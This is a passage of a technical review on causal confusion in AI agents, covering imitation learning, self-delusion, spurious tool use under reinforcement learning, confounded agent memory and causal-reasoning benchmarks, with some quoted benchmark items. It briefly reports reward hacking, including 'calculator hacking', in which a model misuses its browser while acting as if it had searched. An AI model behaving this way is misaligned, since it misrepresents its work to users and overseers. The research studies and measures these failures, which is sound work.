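Larger or more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better robots. Some with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse robots than others with 98.5%. When the reward model for feeding received information about the spoon but not the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot spilled the food on the way to the mouth. A robot with the same limited information but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot did not need information about the food to do the task. The reward model did need it, because the comparisons it learned from depended on the food.

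### What scale changes

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, are more hopeful about imitation. They trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on recordings of people playing more than 40 video games. The scaling tests used about 7,000 of the dataset's more than 8,300 hours of play.

They began with a toy version of the brake light. A small network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three inputs of random noise. It learns from a driver who always brakes for obstacles and never otherwise. Obstacles last for several steps, so the light predicts braking well. The researchers measured how causal the learned policy was by comparing two unusual situations:

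c = log P(brake | obstacle, no light) − log P(brake | light, no obstacle)

A policy that relies on the light scores below zero, and a perfect policy would score infinity. Networks with more layers improved faster, and a network with a single linear layer didn't improve at all, even though a linear rule can solve the task.

No one can list the correct causes of every key press in a commercial game, so the large-scale test measured indirectly how much models relied on them. The models take recent screen images and the player's recent actions as input. The researchers replaced each image, with probability one half, with one from a different scene in the same game, left the actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions of a model that mostly copies past actions would barely change. This score rose with model size and the amount of data, except when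 there was very little data (30 million frames). Larger models also played better on average, and the largest finished a lap in a hovercraft game in 36.8 seconds, compared with 41.1 for the smallest.

The score detects copycats but would miss the original dashboard error. A model that braked because of a light on the screen would get a high score, since swapping the image changes the light too. Scores also kept rising after models had begun to overfit. The large test also doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the 600-million-parameter model had 9 layers and the 300-million one had 20. The project page's summary rightly limits the toy result to ["some types of causal reasoning"]().

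Yue and colleagues also give an example in which scale was not enough. In one maze, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door, and people often press them in passing while turning around. The model pressed all three in about 20% of trials without instructions, and in about 80% when given the text instruction to press the red button. The instruction made clear which part of the players' behaviour opened the door, which was unclear from the recordings alone.

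How far this answers the pessimists of 2022 depends on what the recordings contain. In the toy task, they show the obstacle, including moments when it has just appeared and the light is still off, or when it has gone and the light is still on. A network that also fits those moments will learn the right rule, and more layers and data help it do so. In the shorts and ice cream example, the records leave out the weather, so they contain no such moments. The study is good evidence against the claim that large models keep using shortcuts that their data rule out. It doesn't test what happens when a variable is missing from the data, which is how self-delusion starts.

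### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains self-delusion with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Here θ is the box with the prize and a is the box opened.

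As a prediction of the expert, the model's reasoning is faultless. Before the expert acts, each box has probability 1/2. Once the expert opens box a, the prize must be there, so P(θ = a | a) = 1, and

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Now the model does the choosing. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by opening each box half the time. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked. But a choice made without knowledge of θ says nothing about θ. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves P(θ) at 1/2:

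P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

This is the adjustment formula from the retention calls, with the expert's hidden knowledge as the confounder. The same difference appears in what the model concludes after it sees an outcome o. In both lines below, ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

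The intervention removes the middle term, P(a | θ), which is the evidence an expert's choice would have provided. The model may learn from the results of its action, but not from the fact that it took that action.

A game with five slot machines shows how much damage the extra term can do. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator starts with machine 3 and wins nothing. With the correct formula, the probability that machine 3 is the best falls from 20% to about 8%. With the extra term, it rises to 33%, because choosing machine 3 counts six to one in its favour and losing counts only three to one against it. Each further loss on machine 3 then doubles the imitator's odds that it is the best.

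Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With the extra term, two of the three imitators settled on a wrong machine. One of them played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds. With the correct formula, all three tried several machines and moved towards the best one.

Choosing the correct formula requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box put the prize in it, the first calculation would be right for the model's own choices too, and the expert's records would look exactly the same. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that the records alone aren't enough to determine which calculation is correct.

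Self-delusion disappears when there is no hidden information. If the model is also given the prize's location, its choice is no further evidence of that location, and P(o | θ, a) equals P(o | θ, do(a)). Self-delusion is also small when the model's observations soon reveal what the expert knew, which Ortega and colleagues expect in many practical settings, but it can be large otherwise. Suppose a salesperson offers a discount only to customers who mention a rival's offer on the phone, and the firm's notes record the discount but not the rival's offer. An agent that imitates the notes might offer a discount to a random customer and then treat that customer as having a rival offer. Imitating clinicians carries the same risk, because they see things the chart leaves out. User drift in simulated customers follows from the same mathematics.

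Even a perfect predictor of the records would make this mistake. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that neither a larger model nor more records of the same kind can remove it.

### Asking for the action that precedes success

Developers often want an agent that does better than the average person in its data. They can label each record with its result, then ask the model for the actions that go with a good result. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 design, does this with a target "return", the total reward still to come. Someone who prompts a language model for "the steps that led to a successful outcome" does something similar.

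The answer to such a request is P(a | success), which is proportional to P(success | a) × P(a), so it depends on both how well an action works and how often people took it. In the retention firm's records, only 670 of the 1,490 customers who stayed had received a call (45%). An agent that chose actions in proportion to how often they preceded success would call 45% of customers, although calling everyone is better. Telling the agent each customer's risk group doesn't fix this. Among safe customers who stayed, only 21% had received a call, because staff rarely called them, even though calls helped.

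Imitation can also go wrong when results depend on luck. Suppose one option always pays $5, and a gamble pays $10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every $10 result in the records follows the gamble, so a model asked for the action that precedes $10 will gamble, earning $1 on average instead of $5. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a similar gambling task to show that policies conditioned on a return can fail even with infinite data. Such policies can reliably reach only goals that don't depend on chance in the environment. Ortega and colleagues trace this flaw to the same cause as in the frog example. Whoever runs the model chooses to ask for success, but the model treats the request as evidence that hidden circumstances are already favourable.

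According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), theory guarantees that the method finds the best policy when actions have nearly certain results, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return points to a single best action. A puzzle with a fixed solution may come close to meeting these conditions, but problems involving customers or patients do not.

Douglas and colleagues add a case in which the hidden fact is who is acting. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. If the records come from players who choose at random, a diamond start wins only a quarter of the time, because most players then choose at least one heart. Two thirds of the winners therefore began with a heart, and a model asked to play like a winner starts with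 a heart just as often. Its first move reflects the mistakes random players make after a diamond, even though the model itself would play the remaining cards perfectly.

### Correcting the learner with its own actions

Expert records of the two boxes never contain a frog, so an imitator can't learn from them what to do after finding one. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. At each step of training, the learner predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, says what they would have done, and training raises the probability of that answer. The game then continues from the learner's action, not the expert's. A learner that opens the frog box and is told "the other one" will eventually learn to switch. Ortega and colleagues prove that if the network is flexible enough, this training leads it to treat past actions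 as interventions when making predictions.

In DAgger, an older method, an expert also advises the learner in situations the learner has reached. The advice is meant to stop small errors from leading the learner into unfamiliar states, so a learner that already predicts the expert perfectly gains little from it. But when the expert has knowledge hidden from the learner, the learner needs such advice however well it predicts the expert.

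A fixed set of recordings can't replace the expert. Once the learner departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that contains the learner's action doesn't help, because the prize may have been in a different place in that recording. Ortega and colleagues leave this case as an open problem and say that solving it requires assumptions about what the hidden factors are.

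Training on outcomes can also correct the model without an expert. Douglas and colleagues retrain the model on the games it has played and won, then repeat the process. In the card game, the chance that the model starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. They prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy in games with a limited number of steps and a single win-or-lose result at the end. The proof doesn't cover a target such as $10, where keeping only the $10 results would train the model to always gamble.

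They also tested retraining on a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches were always the same, while those of the other five changed from game to game and only the expert knew them. After learning from experts, a small transformer predicted that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches, as the lock always had for the experts. Retraining the transformer on its own attempts, with failures labelled as such, cut the gap between predicted and actual results from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still lacked the five settings that changed.

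In noughts and crosses, a model asked to play like a winner scored 0.71 when it moved first against a random opponent, with a draw counted as half a win. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it scored 0.83.

### How much of this applies to language models

The experiments on causal confusion used robots, simulated driving and games, and those on self-delusion used slot machines and small networks. But the mathematics of self-delusion applies to any model that predicts a sequence containing its own actions, including a sequence of words. If a user writes the first and third words of a passage and the model writes the second, the model should not treat the second word as evidence of what the user knows or wants, but ordinary next-word prediction does not distinguish it from the user's words.

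Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that it's tacos, and later returns to cheeseburgers. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper and then treats its own guess as established. This kind of error could plausibly explain some of the false statements that language models make and then defend. But neither group measured how many such statements arise this way, and a model could also repeat a false claim because people who write one usually stand by it.

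Text can also help with both errors. Explanations in the prompt helped Chinchilla to experiment, and an explanation may include the fact missing from a record of actions alone. Developers also train current assistants partly on their own outputs. Douglas and colleagues suggest that such training improves capabilities partly because it reduces these errors, but they did not test this on full-scale language models.

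## Whether reinforcement learning and memory correct the problem

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own choices, rather than on other people's choices as imitation does. An agent that stopped the retention calls would lose customers, receive less reward and become less likely to stop them again. This training can also reduce self-delusion, because it includes cases where the model's own guesses fail. So one might hope that it removes any association that fails when the model acts on it.

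### Why an agent's own experience is causal

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, give this hope a formal basis. Confounding requires a common cause of the action and the outcome that the learner can't see. A learner that acts for itself has access to everything its choice depended on. Write s for what the agent saw, a for its action and r for the reward. If s includes every direct cause of the action, then

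P(r | s, do(a)) = P(r | s, a)

In that case, the success rates an agent observes in each situation already measure the effects of its interventions. Reverse causation is also ruled out, because rewards come after actions.

Schulte and Poupart give the example of a hockey or football player whose health affects both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring. The player knows when they are injured, so they can learn how well shooting works when they are injured and when they are healthy. A coach who learns from the same shots without knowing about the injuries has confounded data. Schulte and Poupart use the term observation-equivalence for cases where the policy that produced the data and the policy that learns from it rely on the same observations. Data from other people's actions can also meet this condition. For example, AlphaGo first trained on the games of Go masters, and in Go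 everyone sees the whole board.

A language model agent should normally meet the condition during training, because its choices depend on its prompt and on random sampling, and training uses the same prompt. The condition fails if the learner later trains on a log that omits part of the prompt.

### Free actions and perfect cues

Even when the condition holds, an agent can keep a useless habit because the habit costs nothing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, write the chance of a correct answer to a question x as

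P(R = 1 | x) = Σ_T π(T | x) P(R = 1 | x, T)

where π(T | x) is the probability that the agent chooses tool T. If the answer is equally likely to be right with every tool, the total is the same however the agent chooses. An agent can search the web during an algebra problem, ignore the results and still collect the full reward.

The agent also chooses only its actions, not the situations in which it acts. Suppose every question that needs a web search begins with a certain tag, and no other question does. By trial and error, the agent correctly learns that searching helps on tagged questions. But it can't learn whether the tag or the content of the question makes searching useful, because "search when there is a tag" and "search when the question asks for an obscure fact" earn the same reward throughout training.

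### Searching the web to do arithmetic

Yang and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from a Python interpreter. The model made eight attempts at each question and received a reward only for a correct final answer. In each training run, they added one cue to all the questions of one kind. For factual questions, the cue was a line naming a web index as the source, a "reference" tag, or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues indicates whether a question needs a search.

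After training, the researchers gave the model each test question with and without the cue. The effect of the cue is the difference between the two rates of tool calls:

ΔTool = π(T | question, cue) − π(T | question)

This counts as spurious tool use only if the tool also gives no advantage on the question. The table shows how often the model searched the web on mathematics questions. The grade-school problems came from a dataset that the researchers had not used in training.

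| Cue attached to factual questions in training | Advanced mathematics, with / without cue | Grade-school problems, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web index line | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The largest rise was 39.2 percentage points. Models trained on the same questions without a cue searched at most 1.8 points more often when a test question had one.

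Most of these searches did little harm. With the web index line, the model searched on 40% of the grade-school problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the line. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy on those problems more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. The 9.5-point rise in searches could not by itself cause an 11.8-point drop, so training with this cue must have done other damage too.

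The answer-tag instruction also had to be a very reliable sign of a factual question during training. When at least 80% of the training questions with the instruction were factual, the model searched 12 to 22 percentage points more often on advanced mathematics questions that included it. At 70% or less, the increase was at most about 2 points. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

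### Which tools attract shortcuts

In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues attached programming cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics questions and tested whether these cues made the model run Python on factual questions. This time, the model did so little more often than models trained without cues. The researchers propose that shortcuts form only around a tool the model has learned to use well. During training, accuracy on new factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

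The researchers swapped the cues to test whether the programming cues were just weaker. Search cues attached to mathematics questions didn't make the model run Python on factual questions. Programming cues attached to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. A strong shortcut therefore formed only when the model was improving on the task and the cue's meaning suited the tool.

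If the explanation is right, training an agent to use a tool better could also make it more likely to misuse that tool. But the experiment had only one tool that the model learned to use and one that it didn't, and web search differs from Python in many other ways. Repeating the test after training a model to use Python well would check the explanation much more strongly. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model would stop searching if told that the tag is irrelevant, so it doesn't establish the last of the three conditions for acting on a correlation.

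### Penalising needless calls

The remedy in *Spurious Tool Use* is a tool-necessity reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, sees the question, the tool and what the agent typed into it. It counts a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without that tool. Each unnecessary call costs half a point:

total reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

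A correct answer after one needless search is then worth 0.5 instead of 1. With this reward, the model searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics questions, whether or not they had a cue. Its accuracy with the cue was about as good as without it, or better.

The remedy works by penalizing an action that previously had no penalty, and it depends on someone knowing which actions are useless. That is easy to know for algebra, which doesn't need a web search, but an agent has to find out whether a given customer needs a retention call, and a judge that learned from the same kind of text might make the same mistake. The results are also for mathematics questions, where never searching is a good policy, so they don't show whether the judge would discourage useful searches in less clear-cut cases.

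### How an agent's memory becomes confounded

After deployment, an agent learns mainly from stored records of what it saw, did and concluded in past runs. When a new task begins, the harness adds the records that seem most relevant to the prompt. Some systems turn each record into a list of numbers and retrieve the records closest to the current query. Others link records in a graph and follow the links. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) points out that both designs judge relevance by association and don't check whether anything in a record caused the result. (Even without a stored memory, the history of the current conversation can affect how often an agent succeeds, as later tests show.)

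Suppose the retention agent sees each customer's risk score and phones mostly at-risk customers, but its notes record only who got a call and who stayed. In a later session, it reads in the notes that called customers stayed less often than the rest, and it stops calling. The same model made the calls and read the notes, but it had the risk scores only in the first session, so observation-equivalence fails. Once the calls stop, the agent collects no new evidence that could correct the mistake.

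Keeping only successful runs can also mislead an agent. If an agent starts 90 of its 100 runs with a web search, and half of its runs succeed whether it searches or not, its memory will contain 45 successes that began with a search and 5 that didn't. This looks like strong evidence for searching first because the 45 failures that also began with a search are missing. If the agent copies its stored successes, it will search even more often, and the next batch of records will make searching look even more effective.

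Storing failures with a lesson, such as "I should have called sooner", is only a partial solution. To draw that lesson, the agent must answer a counterfactual question about a single run. Schulte and Poupart show that such hindsight questions require a causal model even when all the data come from the agent's own actions.

### Testing memories with false lessons

*The Trap of Trajectory* tests what agents do with misleading records. The researchers analysed runs from four benchmarks, covering household tasks, school science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. They looked for pairs of correlated variables in which neither caused the other, then checked each pair statistically and by editing the runs. They wrote the resulting 21,972 pairs, which were of three types, into the agents' memories.

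The first type of misleading correlation comes from a confounder that the memory records. In the household tasks, agents that went to the fridge first often succeeded (a correlation of 0.62) because they tended to have cooling tasks. Within one kind of task, the correlation fell to 0.03. In the second type, the memory doesn't record the confounder. For example, well-tuned agents both explored in a spiral and succeeded more often, but the records didn't show how well tuned an agent was. The third type is selection bias. Retrieval favored short runs, and a run could be short because the agent was efficient or because the object happened to be in a convenient place. Among the retrieved runs, the object's location therefore seemed to matter for success.

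With Qwen3.6-27B as the underlying model and no memory, agents got 51.9% of the ordinary household tasks right and followed the spurious links in 7% to 16% of cases, depending on the type. With AriGraph, a graph-based memory, they got 86.2% right but followed the links in 46% to 77% of cases. An agent without a memory never sees the planted records, which makes the rise less alarming. Some of the test questions also ask for a forecast, such as whether a run that began at the fridge will succeed, and someone who didn't know the type of task would be right to say yes. But other questions concern a choice, such as whether to keep exploring in a spiral.

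The proposed remedy, CAMEL, adjusts the numerical representation of each record. It subtracts the average of all records written in the same step, and so removes what they share because of the circumstances rather than their content:

adjusted record = record − average of records from that step

It also stores records based on how much they differ from existing ones, regardless of whether the run succeeded. At retrieval, it finds features that vary more between steps than within them and demotes records whose ranking depends heavily on those features. The table gives results for household tasks with another model, Llama 4 Maverick. The last three columns show how often agents followed each type of spurious link.

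| Memory system | Ordinary tasks correct | Recorded confounder | Unrecorded confounder | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory | 83.4% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 34.2% |
| G-Memory with CAMEL | 91.0% | 22.9% | 38.3% | 15.8% |
| AriGraph | 71.6% | 46.2% | 61.8% | 38.7% |
| AriGraph with CAMEL | 83.2% | 27.2% | 42.5% | 20.3% |

The comparison within each system is fair, since both versions had the same planted records, and the improvement is substantial, but unrecorded confounders still misled the agents in about 40% of cases. CAMEL can remove a hidden influence only if it shows up as a pattern across records, and a step with only one or two records gives a poor estimate of that pattern. The study also planted its misleading links, so it doesn't measure how many build up in a memory during normal use.

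### Removing the names from training data

Developers can also break misleading associations before the model learns them. Gui and Ji (2025) do this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* by replacing the events in each training question with random letters. "Husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1" in one question and "K = 1" in another. GPT-4o-mini makes the replacements, in training and when the model later answers new questions. Because the letters are random, they give no clue to the answer, and the model has to learn from the logical structure.

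They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 100 examples from each of two written benchmarks: CLadder, which asks formal causal questions, and PrOntoQA, which tests deduction. The test questions included "anti-sense" versions, with events swapped so that they defied common sense. On CLadder, when the model wrote out its reasoning, the replacements raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.0% on ordinary questions and from 68.9% to 78.0% on anti-sense ones. On PrOntoQA, they raised anti-sense accuracy from 70.8% to 82.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 99.5% to 87.5%. When 90% of the data was used for training, the replacements lowered ordinary accuracy only from 100% to 99.5% and raised anti-sense accuracy from 74% to 93%.

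These yes-or-no questions contain all the necessary information, and the model had no tools. An agent often needs the variables' names, because if it sees a variable only as "K", it can't use what it learned about interest rates to choose a good experiment. For tool use, a closer equivalent would be to attach the misleading tag to both kinds of question at random. The results at 50% to 70% correlation suggest that this would work, but developers would first have to notice the tag.

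### How far this carries over to large agents

The 39-point rise comes from an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 questions and 30 training steps, so it is not an estimate for a production agent. Commercial training covers far more kinds of task, which should break up many accidental pairings. But a perfect cue can still arise unintentionally when developers assemble training tasks from separate datasets, each with its own wording and tools, because the wording can reveal which tool to use. The answer-tag instruction is itself common in systems that retrieve documents.

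OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives direct evidence that rewards used to train production models can spread an irrelevant habit. It traces why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, although the reward applied only with the prompt. Developers then reused some of the model's outputs as training examples, which reinforced the habit much as a memory of successes would. This case concerns a model's wording rather than how an agent chooses actions.

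A case closer to tool use is "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found it in 11.0 per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. Before seeing the real figures, they had used simulated conversations to forecast a rate of only 1.7 for GPT-5.4, largely because the simulation didn't match real conditions closely enough. They classify the behaviour as reward hacking. The rates show that a pointless tool call can persist in a heavily trained model, though rarely, but not whether a misleading cue triggers it.

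The mechanism therefore probably carries over to large agents, but the small experiments can't show how often it occurs in them. Reinforcement learning should work best against mistakes that quickly lower the reward, such as a code change that makes a test fail. It protects much less against mistakes that have no effect on the reward or cause harm only after the reward is given. For example, if an agent is rewarded for how a retention call went, the reward won't reflect that the customer left three months later.

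## Written tests, and what changes when the model is asked for advice

Developers can check a model for causal mistakes, without letting it act, by giving it written problems with known answers. The best current models do very well on these problems. But the problems usually include all the information needed to solve them and make clear that they are about causes. A manager who asks for a plan often leaves out some of the information the model needs and doesn't make clear that the question is about causes.

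### Problems that supply the causal graph

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a program that writes yes-or-no questions on all three levels of Pearl's ladder. Each question describes a small closed world, states which variables affect which, and gives some probabilities. An invented question in this form might read:

> Retention calls affect satisfaction, and satisfaction affects whether customers stay. Nothing else matters. 60% of customers stay without a call, and 75% stay with one. Will calling a customer make them more likely to stay?

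The answer is yes. Nothing in this world influences both the call and the outcome, so the observed difference is the call's effect. Other questions include a confounder, and one type is about whether to compare outcomes group by group or overall, the choice the retention firm faced.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and gave them to old and new models. GPT-3.5 got 55.5% right and the 2023 version of GPT-4 got 71.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 got 81.4% when it answered immediately and 94.7% when it reasoned first. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 84.4% and 93.5%. On the group-by-group questions, GPT-4 got 37.8% and GPT-5.5 with reasoning got about 92%, though there were only 74 of these questions.

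Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. A model can answer many questions about average effects by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". The retention firm would stop the calls if it applied that rule to its totals. To test how far such rules go, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, the presence of certain words and which of two probabilities is larger. It got 87% right. Small language models also learned quickly. Qwen2.5-3B went from 52% to over 94% after training on 16,000 published CLadder questions.

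This weakens a result from the previous section. Gui and Ji raised the same small model's CLadder score by replacing events with random letters, but they left the probabilities in place, so the model could still have learned to compare the first two probabilities.

Deleting parts of the questions gave further reason for doubt. When the researchers removed the background, the causal graph or both, five leading models' scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A model might reconstruct a missing graph from the remaining probabilities, which show how the variables are related. But when the researchers removed probabilities needed for the answer, the models still beat guessing by 11 to 21 points. Small changes in wording could also have large effects. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never after the researchers cut "hard" from "hard-working".

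Clarke and colleagues favor the explanation that recent models saw CLadder questions during training and picked up the generator's patterns. Their results by question type fit this poorly. The forest got every question about colliders (common effects of two variables) right, because the answer depends only on whether the question contains a negation. GPT-5.6 Sol, even with reasoning, got only 69.7% of these. On questions about what would have happened in a particular case, the forest did no better than chance, at 48.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.4%. A model that relied on the generator's patterns should do best where the patterns are simplest, so shortcuts probably explain only part of the high scores.

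### Problems that give only correlations

In Corr2Cause, a test from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the model has to work out the causal graph. Each problem describes a closed system of two to six variables, named by letters. The model reads which variables correlate and which become independent when others are held fixed, and then judges a causal claim. The claim counts as true only if it holds in every graph that fits the description.

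Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, print an item with five variables, A to E. The premise includes the statements that A is independent of B, and that B and D are independent given A and C. The claim is that A and C have at least one common effect. It is true, and four steps are enough to show it:

1. A and B are unrelated, but each has a direct link to C. If C caused either of them, A and B would correlate, so both must cause C.
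2. C and D also have a direct link. If D caused C, holding C fixed would create a correlation between B and D, as selecting on a common effect does. The premise rules this out, so C causes D.
3. A and D have a direct link too. D can't cause A, because A causes C and C causes D, which would make a loop. So A causes D.
4. D is therefore an effect of both A and C.

Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are true, so a model that always says no gets 85% right. The main score is therefore F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true claims the model finds):

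F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Always answering no scores zero. In 2023, random guessing scored 20.4 and GPT-4 scored 29.1. The best of 17 models, the much smaller BART MNLI, scored 33.4. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested models trained to reason. They gave the models instructions for the PC algorithm, a standard method for recovering causal graphs, either in a single prompt or in four separate stages. Sun and colleagues gave similar instructions in a single prompt, or had the model write out the graph in a fixed format before judging the claim.

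| Model | Year of test | F1, single prompt | F1, stages or graph first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 29.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 85.4 | 88.6 |

The later models got instructions that GPT-4 didn't, so some of the improvement in the table comes from the instructions rather than the models. The improvement is still large for a task on which most models once did little better than guessing.

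Writing out the graph helps because the model doesn't have to keep track of it in prose. On the item above, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, lost track of the link between A and D, and answered no. After writing down the graph, it answered yes. An extra round of analysis in prose lowered its scores. To test whether the model used the graph, Sun and colleagues hid the premise and substituted a graph that gave the claim the opposite answer. The model switched its answer in 90% of cases.

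Both benchmarks leave out the main difficulty of the retention case. CLadder includes the causal graph in the question, and Corr2Cause guarantees that there are no hidden variables, but a real firm's records come with neither a graph nor that guarantee. Many claims in Corr2Cause also can't be settled from correlations. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) extends the task with interventions, which a later section discusses.

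### Datasets with fewer and fewer hints

CausalPitfalls is closer to an analyst's work, because the model gets data. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which covers 15 challenges, including Simpson's paradox, selection bias and whether an effect found in one population holds in another. Each challenge has five questions and five simulated datasets of more than 500 cases, for a total of 75 questions and 75 datasets. Because the researchers wrote the equations that produced the data, they know the true effects.

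The five questions differ in how much help they give. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment causally affects the outcome.

The model either read the raw data and answered directly, or wrote code to analyse the data and then interpreted the output. GPT-4o graded the answers against a detailed rubric. Three statistics students also graded 150 answers, and GPT-4o's scores differed from theirs by an average of 11% of the available points. The table shows the percentage of points earned by four of the ten models.

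| Model | All challenges, direct | All challenges, with code | Confounding and selection, direct | Confounding and selection, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 17.3 | 47.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 18.7 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 4.7 |

Code helped most of the stronger models, especially with confounding. It hurt Mistral-7B, whose programs often failed. Even o4-mini didn't always benefit, and its score on inferring causal structure fell from 37.0 to 26.7.

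Removing the hints lowered scores more. With code, GPT-4.1 fell from 57.8 on the easiest questions to 19.7 on the hardest, and o4-mini from 56.7 to 32.8. Some of this drop may come from the grading, since the easiest version also asks for adjusted rates and confidence intervals, which a model may leave out if it isn't asked for them. But we would expect such a drop if these models could adjust for a confounder once someone pointed it out, and often didn't look for one themselves.

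The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't indicate what current models can do. In one set of results from *CausalDS* (2026), a newer test of causal data analysis, GPT-5.5 passed 81.0% of the time and GPT-6 passed 96.1%. The effect of hints is more interesting than the scores and would be worth measuring again on current models.

### Changing the names

A model can answer a causal question correctly because it has memorized the fact, as the "causal parrots" conjecture predicts. Testers can check for this by changing the names or wording while keeping the problem the same. Du and colleagues gave three models data showing that a drink either helped or harmed people's health, and named the drink either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial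 under both names, even when the data showed harm.

Newer models depend less on familiar names, at least in formal problems. On the published CLadder sets, GPT-5.5 with reasoning answered 94.1% of questions correctly when the variables had nonsense names and 95.2% when the causal links contradicted common sense, about the same as on ordinary questions. It can't have recalled those answers from general knowledge.

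Renaming variables or rewording claims also exposes models that have learned a benchmark's surface patterns. In 2023, Jin and colleagues trained a small model on Corr2Cause until it reached an F1 of 94.7. When they reworded the claims without changing their meaning, its score fell to 55.5. A trained version of GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when A, B and C became Z, Y and X. Qwen3.5-27B, which had no special training for the task, had much smaller drops. When it wrote out the graph first, it scored 86.4 on the original items in one run, 82.8 with new letters and 84.2 with reworded claims.

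New problems are a stronger check than old problems with new names. Clarke and colleagues also used CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions about abstract variables. Every commercial model they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The random forest, which has no language ability, scored 79.1%. These results suggest that success on CLadder doesn't carry over, but the fault may lie partly in the prompt, which demanded a one-word answer, or in the answer key. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, which is odd given how far apart they are in ability.

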